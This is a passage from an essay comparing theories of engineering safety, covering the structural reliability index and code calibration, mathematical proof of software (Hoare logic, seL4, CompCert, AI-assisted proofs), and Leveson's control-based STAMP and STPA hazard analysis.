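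The safety factor can mislead even more when one load offsets another. In another of the team's examples, a structure's own weight presses on its windward side with 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind pulls on the same side with 500. The net pull is 100, and the material can take 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, its pull becomes 600, the net pull reaches 200, and the structure fails. According to the bureau's study, engineers have attributed the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

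### The reliability index

In 1947 Alfred Freudenthal proposed treating load and strength as random quantities, so that engineers could estimate how likely the load was to exceed the strength. Cornell proposed a practical version for building codes in 1969. It needs only two numbers for each quantity, the mean (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely values scatter around the mean.

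Let R be the strength of a structure and S the effect of the load on it, in the same units. The safety margin is R − S, and the structure fails if this is negative. The mean margin is μR − μS. If strength and load vary independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(σR² + σS²). The *reliability index*, β, is the number of these standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

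β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

If strength and load both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the margin between them does too. The probability of failure is then the area under the margin's curve more than β standard deviations below the mean. Raising β by 1 cuts this probability very roughly tenfold, according to *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, an article from the American Institute of Steel Construction.

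Two hypothetical designs each have a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, which gives a safety factor of 2. The load has a standard deviation of 20 in both, and the designs differ only in how much their strength varies.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety factor | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of margin | 28.3 | 44.7 |
| Reliability index β | 3.5 | 2.2 |
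| Probability of failure | 0.0002 | 0.013 |

Design B is about sixty times as likely to fail as Design A. If the standard deviation of its strength stays at 40, Design B needs a mean strength of about 258 to match Design A, a safety factor of 2.6. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, it needs a mean of about 373, a factor of 3.7. Engineers can therefore use calculations to explain why one structure needs a larger margin than another, which is a large part of meeting the derivation test.

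In Cornell's version, β could change when engineers wrote the same condition for failure in a different way. The bureau's study illustrates this flaw with a steel beam. Comparing the load with the beam's bending strength gives a β of 3.97, while comparing the stress in the beam with the stress that steel can bear gives 4.28. Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind removed the discrepancy in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). In their method, engineers plot every uncertain quantity on its own axis, measured in standard deviations from its mean. β is the shortest distance from the point where every quantity is at its mean to the boundary between the combinations of values that cause failure and those that don't. Rewriting the equation doesn't move the boundary, so it doesn't change β.

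This method still leaves the choice of distribution to the engineer. For the bureau's beam, it gives about 4.3 if the steel's yield stress is assumed to follow a bell curve. Ellingwood's team used a lognormal distribution, which makes very weak steel less likely, and got 5.14. The corresponding probabilities of failure are about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 7 million. Engineers seldom have enough tests of extremely weak steel to tell which curve is right. The bureau's study therefore calls such probabilities "notional" and recommends using them for comparing designs at most.

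### Calibrating the codes

Code writers using this theory first had to decide how large β should be. Ellingwood's team used *calibration*, which means working out the β that existing designs already had. They collected statistics on loads and materials, designed typical beams, columns and walls by the codes of 1979, and calculated β for each.

The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. Many common members fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed that these were satisfactory. The team chose a target of 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with either its occupants and contents or snow. The target was 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. They then searched for a few simple factors that would bring most designs close to these targets. For a roof under snow, the result was:

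φR ≥ 1.2D + 1.6S

Here D is the weight of the roof and S is now the snow load specified in the code. R is the nominal strength, and φ is a number below 1 that depends on the material and on how the member might fail. Designers use these factors and never have to calculate a probability.

The formula corrects the problem with the two roofs. Suppose each has to carry a total load of 100. The heavy roof's load is 80 of its own weight and 20 of snow, and the light roof's is 20 of its own weight and 80 of snow. The old method would have given both the same strength. Under the formula, the heavy roof needs a factored strength of 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20, or 128, while the light roof needs 1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 80, or 152, which is 19% more.

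### A foundation or a tidier statement of practice

In his history for NIST, Ellingwood writes that the probabilistic theory has become the basis of American structural design practice. He traces later American codes for bridges, offshore structures and nuclear plants to the 1980 study, and notes that standards bodies in Europe, Japan, Australia and elsewhere adopted similar rules for combining loads.

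The calculations also revealed differences in safety that experience had not. Under the old codes, one typical concrete beam with minimum reinforcement against shear had a β of 2.0, and an inspected brick wall had 7.4. Probably no one had chosen to make brick walls so much safer than beams. The new factors also made designs more consistent. For a representative set of steel beams, the range of β narrowed from 2.1–3.1 to 2.5–3.0.

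On the other reading, the theory mostly restated what engineers already did. Köhler's lecture notes *Calibration* (2020) describe design standards as simple rules that represent current best practice and account for reliability only implicitly. The 1980 targets were averages from old designs, so they would have been stricter if earlier engineers had been more cautious.

Ellingwood's team sometimes followed custom where it conflicted with theory. The calculations supported a factor of about 1.10 on a building's own weight, but the team used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept a number as low as 1.10. The earthquake target of 1.75 implies a notional probability of failure about thirty times as high as the target of 3.0. The team kept the lower target because existing structures seemed to perform well, and because they suspected that the simplified calculations missed some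 of a building's real strength. They did not argue that people should accept a higher risk in earthquakes, and they left the profession to debate whether to raise the target.

No theory of structures could determine how much risk a society should accept, so it is reasonable to take the target from practice. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the JCSS, an international committee on structural safety, instead derives targets from the costs and benefits of making structures safer. It describes its values as tentative and compatible with calibration studies. The theory's weakness is that it gives only notional probabilities, while a cost-benefit calculation needs real ones. Engineers can use the theory to show that a light roof needs more strength than a heavy one to be equally safe, but they still rely largely on the record of past buildings to judge whether either roof is safe enough.

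The Eurocodes combine theory and custom in a similar way. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* calls their approach semi-probabilistic. Designers check each *limit state*, a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement, by applying separate partial factors to loads and strengths. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions more advanced probabilistic methods as an alternative.

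A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first. In the UK, the first generation normally applies until 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocode 3 design of steel structures plated structural elements*. Engineers have not settled how safe the new codes should be. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe a continuing discussion of target reliability and load factors. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor on self-weight for materials that vary little, and slightly higher factors for wind and snow, to make reliability more uniform. The change to self-weight resembles the one that Ellingwood's team thought American engineers would reject in 1980.

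### What the two theories leave out

Plasticity and probability have remained largely separate theories. Plastic theory deals with the collapse of whole structures, while the 1980 calibration calculated β for individual members and ignored how a strong beam can help a weak one. Some experts in plasticity also distrusted the probabilities. Michael Horne, who had written a standard book on plastic design with Baker and Heyman, replied to Heyman's criticisms in Horne (1973), *Correspondence on Plastic Design and Limit State Design by J. Heyman*. He disagreed with Heyman about deflections and stability, but thought Heyman's reservations about the assumed loads had some justification because of the "dubious nature of stochastic calculations" for extreme conditions.

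The lower-bound theorem also doesn't cover several other kinds of failure. It excludes brittle fracture, because a material that cracks suddenly can't hold its share of the load while other parts take up theirs. It also excludes buckling, which happens when a plastic ruler pressed at both ends bows sideways, long before the plastic would crush. The load at which a slender column buckles depends on its stiffness and shape, so a stronger steel with the same stiffness would make no difference. Doubling the column's length cuts that load to a quarter. Engineers therefore still need elastic analysis to check stability, as Heyman acknowledges. Nor does the theorem cover fatigue, which can break a structure under repeated loads that it could easily carry once.

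Probability theory can include failures such as buckling and fatigue, in the sense that engineers can calculate a reliability index (β) for any limit state. But they first need an equation for the load at which a column buckles or the number of cycles after which a weld cracks, and each equation comes from a theory specific to that mechanism. For these failures, the reliability index is closer to a framework than a unifying theory. It gives engineers a common scale for the results, but they can't use it to discover that a column might buckle.

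Neither theory accounts for gross errors, such as a designer misreading a drawing or a contractor leaving out half the bolts. According to the bureau's study, the basic calculation tacitly assumes that the probability distributions include all the uncertainties in a design. Those distributions, however, come largely from tests and measurements of properly made members. Suppose 1 structure in 1,000 built to Design A has only half its intended strength because of a mistake. Its mean strength then equals its mean load, so it has an even chance of failing. Averaged over all the structures, such mistakes add 0.0005 to the probability of failure, more than twice the 0.0002 the engineer calculated.

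## The case for proof as the core of software safety

Theories of structural safety leave out gross errors, such as a misread drawing, but almost every software failure comes from an error of this kind. A program doesn't rust or crack, so if it does something harmful, somebody made a mistake in writing it or in deciding what it should do. A theory of software safety therefore has to deal with mistakes, and since the 1960s some computer scientists have argued that mathematical proof can do this.

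The case for proof starts from the idea that bridge engineers have to measure steel, and the measurements vary, while the rules of a programming language fix what each line of a program does. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming "an exact science" because anyone can, in principle, work out everything a program will do from its text alone. If he was right, programmers can prove that a program works in every case, much as geometers prove that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

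### What testing cannot show

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) explained why programmers might need such proofs. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, or about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but testing the circuit on every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

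Engineers can test a beam at a few loads and infer the rest, since a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15. They can't do this with a computer's multiplier, which may be right for a billion pairs of numbers and still be wrong for the next one. The computer will multiply only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, but the multiplier has to be right for all of them because nobody knows which ones will come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show that bugs are present but "never to show their absence". People have to look at how the multiplier is built to be convinced that it works.

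He also pointed out that the problem gets worse as programs grow. The probabilities that each component is correct multiply, as in Lusser's law for missiles, so a large program can be unlikely to be correct even if each component almost certainly is.

Other computer scientists wanted to improve testing instead. At a NATO conference in 1968, Llewelyn and Wickens called for ways to measure software by experiment, with more tests where customers needed more confidence (Cusick, 2019, *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*). That approach led to the statistical models that Ushakov criticised. The approach can support a claim that a program rarely fails in ordinary use, but a claim that the program will never do a particular dangerous thing needs a different kind of evidence.

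### How to prove a program correct

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, set out a method for checking programs drawn as flowcharts. The programmer labels each arrow with a statement that should be true whenever the computer follows that arrow, such as "the total is the sum of the first i numbers". The programmer then checks each box separately to confirm that if the statement on the arrow into it is true, the statement on the arrow out will be true after the box's command runs. If every box passes, all the statements hold for as long as the program runs, so a finite number of checks can cover an unlimited number of runs.

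Hoare turned this into a short list of rules for the text of a program. His basic unit, now called a *Hoare triple* and usually written {P} Q {R}, means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. His rule for assignment, the command that stores a new value in a variable, works backwards. The condition that must be true before x := f is the condition wanted afterwards, with each x replaced by f. For example, if x should be 10 after x := x + 1, then x + 1 must be 10 beforehand, so x must be 9.

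The online textbook Software Foundations, in *Hoare Logic, Part II*, applies the rule to a program of three lines that swaps the values of X and Y:

1. X := X + Y
2. Y := X − Y
3. X := X − Y

If X starts as 5 and Y as 3, X becomes 8, then Y becomes 5, and then X becomes 3. To show that the program swaps any two numbers m and n, we must prove the triple {X = m and Y = n} program {X = n and Y = m}. The proof starts with the goal and works backward from the program's last line.

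| Line | What has to be true before it runs | The same, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 3. X := X − Y | X − Y = n and Y = m | X − Y = n and Y = m |
| 2. Y := X − Y | X − (X − Y) = n and X − Y = m | Y = n and X − Y = m |
| 1. X := X + Y | Y = n and (X + Y) − Y = m | Y = n and X = m |

The bottom row matches the starting condition, which completes the proof.

The proof also shows what the program depends on. Computers store numbers in a limited space, and X + Y may not fit. Hoare noted that a computer might then stop, store the largest number it can, or wrap round to zero like the mileage counter in an old car. The proof needs (X + Y) − Y to equal X. This holds if addition and subtraction both wrap round, but it can fail if the computer caps numbers at the largest it can store. Suppose that the largest number is 10, and X and Y start as 7 and 6. The program then leaves X as 6, but Y as 4 instead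 of 7. A programmer who has the proof can predict this failure without running the program, which is what a unifying theory should make possible.

A proof about a loop also needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after each pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with r equal to x and q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. When it divides 17 by 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start and stays true because each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by the same amount. The loop stops when r is smaller than y, so q is then the quotient and r the remainder.

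If y is 0, however, the loop never stops. Hoare's theorem is still true, because it only describes what will hold if the program finishes. Floyd proved that a program finishes by finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. Here r falls by y on each pass, so the loop must end if y is above 0.

The logic also explains several habits of good programmers. Early programs were full of jumps, commands that send the computer to another place in the program. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, writes that jumps make proofs more complicated. IBM adopted jump-free programming after two theorists proved that it could handle any task. Hoare also credits theory with type-checking, in which the computer confirms that a variable meant for one kind of value never receives another, and with hiding the internal data of one part of a program from the rest.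 All three habits limit how much of a program a person must consider to understand one line. Floyd–Hoare logic therefore does fairly well on the derivation test for writing code.

### A proved kernel and a proved compiler

The best-known proof of a working program is for seL4, an operating-system *kernel*. A kernel has unlimited control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave, then a more detailed one, then the C code. They proved that the code always behaves as the abstract specification allows. The kernel will therefore never crash, as long as the compiler, the hardware and some unverified code work properly.

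Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line it covers. The whole project took about 25 person-years. According to slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre that hosted the project, 12 of those went to verifying the kernel and 10 to building general tools. The team expected a second such verification to take about 6 person-years.

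Testing had found 16 bugs in seL4. According to NICTA, verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, because the team had spent only two months on testing and debugging combined. But the proof was clearly good at finding mistakes, including some in the specification, which was supposed to define correct behaviour. It could reveal mistakes in the specification only where they caused some conflict, for instance with the code. If both had contained the same mistake, the proof could still have succeeded.

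The plan to prove the kernel correct also changed its design. Programs that do several things at once are much harder to reason about, so Klein's team designed for a single processor and mostly switched off interruptions to the kernel's work. They found that designing for proof improved the kernel and, surprisingly, rarely made it slower.

The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler correctly translated the program into instructions for the processor, but compilers turned out to have many bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah describe Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed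 on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of them was CompCert, a compiler for which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France had written a machine-checked proof. Csmith found some bugs in the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not then cover. CompCert also produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit, because its model of the processor left out the size limit. But Yang's team found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where most of the optimisation happens, although they had found such errors in every other compiler. They spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 it was the only compiler in which they could no longer find any wrong translations.

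This is better evidence than the seL4 team's count of its own bugs, because outsiders used the same method on proved and unproved compilers. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover or in its assumptions.

### Who checks the proof, and against what

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of program correctness would never earn much trust. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because their colleagues have read the proof, taught it and used it in other work, but proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this.

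This objection seems to apply even more strongly to proofs written by AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by agents running its model Claude. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for it, reports that the agents took 11 days, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 13 million lines. Few people will ever read much of a proof that long.

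Defenders of proof reply that people don't need to read every line, because a program called a *proof checker* can confirm that each step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to trust the checker and read the final statement of the proof. The scrutiny De Millo and his co-authors wanted is still useful, but people can apply it to one checker that thousands of proofs share.

Checkers have bugs as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one in Lean, the checker used for Anthropic's proof. Lean had two ways of running code inside a proof, and they gave different answers about whether the same piece of text was empty. Using both produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. It is unlikely to affect Anthropic's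 proof, because using the faster of the two ways adds an assumption to a proof, and Anthropic reports that its proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

James Fetzer made a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can be about a program as an abstract object, but a running computer is a physical thing, and we can learn how it will behave only from experience. Hoare had largely accepted this in 1969, when he wrote that even if the program, compiler and hardware design were all proved, the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence. Bridge engineers have the same problem, because they can't use the lower-bound theorem to find out whether a particular batch of steel is ductile. Fetzer was right that proof can't replace measurement, but that doesn't make proof any worse than other engineering theories.

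Engineers can take less on trust if they prove things about lower levels of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. Their proof is about the bytes that the processor runs, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust a formal description of the processor, which they took from the organisation that maintains its design. While working on the proof, they found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in that description.

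In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems, each running across several computers, whose developers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None were in the protocols that the developers had verified. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the places where verified code met unverified code. A crash affects users the same way wherever the bug lies, but testers can use a list of a proof's assumptions to decide where to look for bugs.

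### Reliable software without proof

Nearly all the software in use in the 1990s had not been proved correct, yet most of it worked well. Hoare asked why in his 1996 paper to a conference of researchers who worked on proof. In the 1970s many of them had expected unreliable programs to cause disasters and to limit how large software could become. By 1996 telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code. Hoare cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand computer-related deaths, which found that software errors explained only about ten. Most of those came from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

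Hoare gave much of the credit for software's reliability to methods that other engineers also use. Experienced colleagues reviewed each stage of a project before the next could begin. He thought demanding tests were useful mainly because they exposed bad working methods and drove careless programmers out of the job. Programmers also *over-engineered*, writing extra code to handle problems that should never arise. Telephone companies, for example, ran programs that looked for suspicious records and reset them to safe values, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare compared this extra code with the safety factor of a beam, though nobody could put a number on the margin it gave.

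To explain why debugging works, he imagined two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Swatting whatever bites you soon gets rid of the first kind. Debugging likewise removes the errors that cause frequent failures, so a program can be very far from correct and still fail rarely. In a mature program, he wrote, a typical newly found error might not be expected to cause trouble again for 5,000 years. If users still find 100 new errors a year, the program must contain about half a million. Fixing each one as it appeared would take 1,000 years to lower the error rate by a fifth.

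Software became fairly safe mostly through a collection of methods, and Hoare himself wrote that proof had played only a small direct part. This weakens the case for proof as the core of software safety. Hoare did argue that theory had shaped how people wrote programs, through ideas such as types. But he also wrote that there was "no single theory" for all stages of software development, or even for all the components of one program, and he urged researchers to work on unifying the theories they had. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his "basic mistake" to have set up proof in opposition to testing, when each supports the other.

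The mosquito argument assumes that errors turn up by chance. An attacker who reads the code can look for an error that would otherwise take 5,000 years to turn up, and trigger it the same day. Hoare wrote in 2009 that he had expected fatal accidents to persuade industry to take up proof, but that hackers had done it instead. Amazon now uses automated proof in the security controls of its online storage. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Amazon runs the proving software there a billion times a day. A computer can do these proofs without help because they deal with narrow questions in a simple logical language.

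### What cheaper proofs change

The other main reason so few programs had proofs was the amount of work required, which AI has greatly reduced. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days, including the time spent inventing their method. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, and would have been extremely tedious to write by hand. It also covers several processors working at once, which Klein's team had left for future work. The two projects proved different things, so the effort they took isn't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

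People still did much of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and played a large part in designing its intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Other teams report similar progress. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, reports that AI agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025.

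The objections about length and tedium are therefore much weaker. It may also be practical to prove the correctness of the surrounding code where Fonseca's team found bugs, which would leave fewer assumptions that could be wrong. Some AI safety researchers hope to go much further and prove that an AI system will not cause harm, an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. To do this, they would need to define harm precisely enough to write it in formal logic.

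### The specification problem

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of JPL studied 387 software errors that testers found late in the development of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Most of the errors that affected safety came from written requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Few were slips inside a single piece of code. Earlier tests had probably removed many of those, so Lutz's results don't show that coding errors are rare in general. But they suggest that a proof against the written requirements would often miss the dangerous errors that remain after careful programming.

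Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case in this respect. Its statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. Anthropic reports that this line was the only Lean code humans wrote for the project. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the version in Lean's standard library.

The main theorem about xv6 is harder to judge. It covers what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the computer may print "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, and nothing else. But the theorem doesn't require the computer to print anything, so a machine that stayed blank forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and note that anyone can run the kernel to see that it responds. Their theorems also don't rule out one program secretly reading another's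 data. They stress that they proved one exact statement, not that xv6 is free of bugs.

A defender of proof can answer that safety needs only a partial specification. "No program can alter the kernel's memory" is short and important, and the xv6 proof covers it. People can review a page of such statements much more easily than thousands of lines of code. A partial specification works well when the harm happens inside the computer. If the harm is a crashed aircraft, the specification also has to describe wings, runways and weather, and the people writing it may not know which facts will matter.

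AI can help to write specifications too. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes agents that translate existing code into a formal language and infer its specification. This can save a lot of work, but a specification inferred from code describes what the code does, including anything it does wrong. An agent given the control software of the Airbus at Warsaw might have inferred that reverse thrust requires weight on both main landing gears, and then proved that the software always obeyed this rule. Somebody would still have had to find the danger by asking how the aircraft would stop if one side touched down nine seconds after the other.

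## The case that safety is a control problem

Nancy Leveson has spent much of her career looking for a systematic way to find dangers like the one at Warsaw. She started after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft asked for help with a torpedo's software. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that by about 2000 she was discouraged, because engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the engineers wrongly assumed accidents happen because components fail. In her view, accidents happen when nobody adequately controls how a system behaves. A broken part can cause that loss of control, but so can a mistaken requirement or a missing report. If she is right, reliability theory and proof each deal with part of a larger problem, and control is the common core of safety.

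### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from *safety constraints*, which are limits on what a system may do, such as "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving". A *controller* enforces a constraint by giving commands and receiving feedback about their effects. The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. To choose the right command, it needs a *process model*, a picture of the current state of what it controls and how that state can change. A train driver keeps this model in her head. A program that works the doors may need only a few stored values, such as "train stopped" and "doors closed".

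Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, switched off the engines because its process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground.

The same thing can happen to a government. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) analyses an accident in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested the water. The private laboratories that took over did not have to tell the responsible ministries when they found bacteria, so officials still believed the water was safe.

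Two controllers can also interfere with each other. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the air traffic controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system gave the pilots conflicting instructions.

Control can also weaken over the years. Budget cuts and pressure to launch had weakened NASA's safety work before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Accidents seldom follow such cuts immediately, so managers can easily conclude that the cuts did no harm and make more.

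### A hazard analysis of train doors

Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Engineers first list the hazards they want to prevent. For automatic train doors, Leveson lists six, including doors that open while the train is moving, doors that close on somebody, and doors that nobody can open in an emergency. The engineers then turn each hazard into a constraint. Two of the constraints conflict, because the doors should open only at a platform, but passengers must be able to escape from a burning train between stations. Leveson resolves this by allowing the doors to open anywhere in an emergency if the train has stopped.

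Next the engineers draw the control loop. Here a door controller sends "open" and "close" commands to a motor, and sensors report the position of the doors and the speed and position of the train. The engineers then go through the commands one by one, looking for four kinds of unsafe control action. For the train doors, the results might include these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | "Open" | "Close" |
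|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | Passengers can't leave a stopped train that is on fire | The train leaves with its doors open |
| It gives a command that is unsafe | The doors open between stations at full speed | The doors close on a passenger |
| It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doors open just before the train stops | The doors start to close after the train has moved off |
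| It stops a command too soon or continues it too long | The doors stop half open during an evacuation | The motor keeps pushing after the doors hit somebody's arm |

Each entry leads to a more detailed requirement. The last one, for example, requires the motor to stop and reverse within a set time after the door meets an obstruction. These requirements need careful wording because, as Leveson points out, a rule about what to do "when the door is open" leaves out the case where the controller can't tell whether the door is open. A safer rule lets the train move only when the controller has confirmed that every door is closed.

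Finally, the engineers trace the control loop to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the controller may open the doors once the train's speed is zero, and it measures speed by counting the turns of a wheel. On icy rails, hard braking can lock the wheels, so the train slides into the station. The sensor correctly reports that the wheel isn't turning, so the controller calculates a speed of zero and opens the doors while the train is still moving. No part has failed. The designers could prevent this by measuring the speed at an axle that has no brakes.

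Engineers might miss this danger with an older method, *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. They would consider a wheel sensor that sticks or goes dead, but perhaps not one that accurately measures a sliding wheel. A good analyst could include the sliding wheel in a fault tree, but Leveson complains that fault trees do little to help analysts think of it.

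### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson acknowledged in her book that few formal comparisons had been made between STPA and older methods, but the informal ones she describes are encouraging. Analysts who applied STPA to the US missile defence system found ways an interceptor could launch by accident that earlier analyses had missed. In some of these scenarios, every component met its requirements. But the earlier work included extensive studies of individual components, so part of the improvement may have come from analysing the whole system, which engineers could also do with a fault tree.

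Engineers from the Japanese space agency and MIT, Leveson's university, tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. They identified every cause listed in the existing fault trees, which NASA had reviewed, and others involving software and human error. This is a good result for STPA, although a second analysis of almost any system will probably find something new.

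Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) made a fairer comparison in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

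| Method | Average share of all the requirements found | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 116 |

The students produced about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about a quarter longer. The methods' shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement or the score counted duplicates separately. Either way, the score measures how much the students wrote, not what proportion of the real dangers they found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also scored the variety of the requirements, and STPA did best again, but they took some of their categories from Leveson's book. The results for each method come from only three group reports, all by people with little experience of safety analysis.

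Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used experienced analysts instead. One applied FMEA and another applied STPA to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. The FMEA analyst found 21 hazards and the STPA analyst found 22, and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results. But the two lists were quite different. The paper's table shows 8 hazards found only with FMEA and 11 found only with STPA, though a diagram in the same paper gives 9 for STPA. Leveson would expect STPA to be better at finding dangerous interactions between components. About two of the hazards found only with STPA were of this kind and none of those found only with FMEA were, but both analysts found several others of this kind. Because only one person used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came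 from the methods and how much from the people.

Together, these studies make a reasonable case for adding STPA to the older methods but a weak one for replacing them. Some nuclear engineers already combine the two by putting the unsafe control actions they find with STPA into fault trees.

### Normal accidents and high reliability organisations

Sociologists had proposed general theories of accidents before Leveson did. Charles Perrow developed his after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before operators can respond. Extra safety devices can make things worse because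 they add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that do dangerous work for long periods with few disasters, and called them *high reliability organisations*. They attributed this record to constant learning, plenty of redundancy, agreement that safety and performance are both important, and junior staff who can act on their own in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman can call off a landing.

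Dulac and colleagues think both theories are too simple. They accept Perrow's account of what makes systems dangerous, but object that he considers only one remedy, redundancy. Designers can also make a system simpler and more loosely coupled. They also don't have to foresee every accident to prepare for it, since lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship.

They object that the organisations La Porte and Roberts studied had a relatively easy problem. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can wait for better weather, but NASA was under pressure to launch the space shuttle on schedule despite thousands of unresolved problems. The seaman's authority is safe because it covers one simple decision. In a tightly coupled system, several people acting on their own initiative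 can together cause an accident, even if each decision seems sensible to the person making it.

Supporters of the older theories have reasonable answers to this. Perrow's supporters could say that organisations choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these are efficient, so a safer design may be possible but never get built. Supporters of La Porte and Roberts could say that air traffic is loosely coupled because controllers work hard to keep it that way, and that other organisations can learn from them. The safety of air traffic control is therefore compatible with all three theories and can't help us choose between them.

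### Has STAMP stood still?

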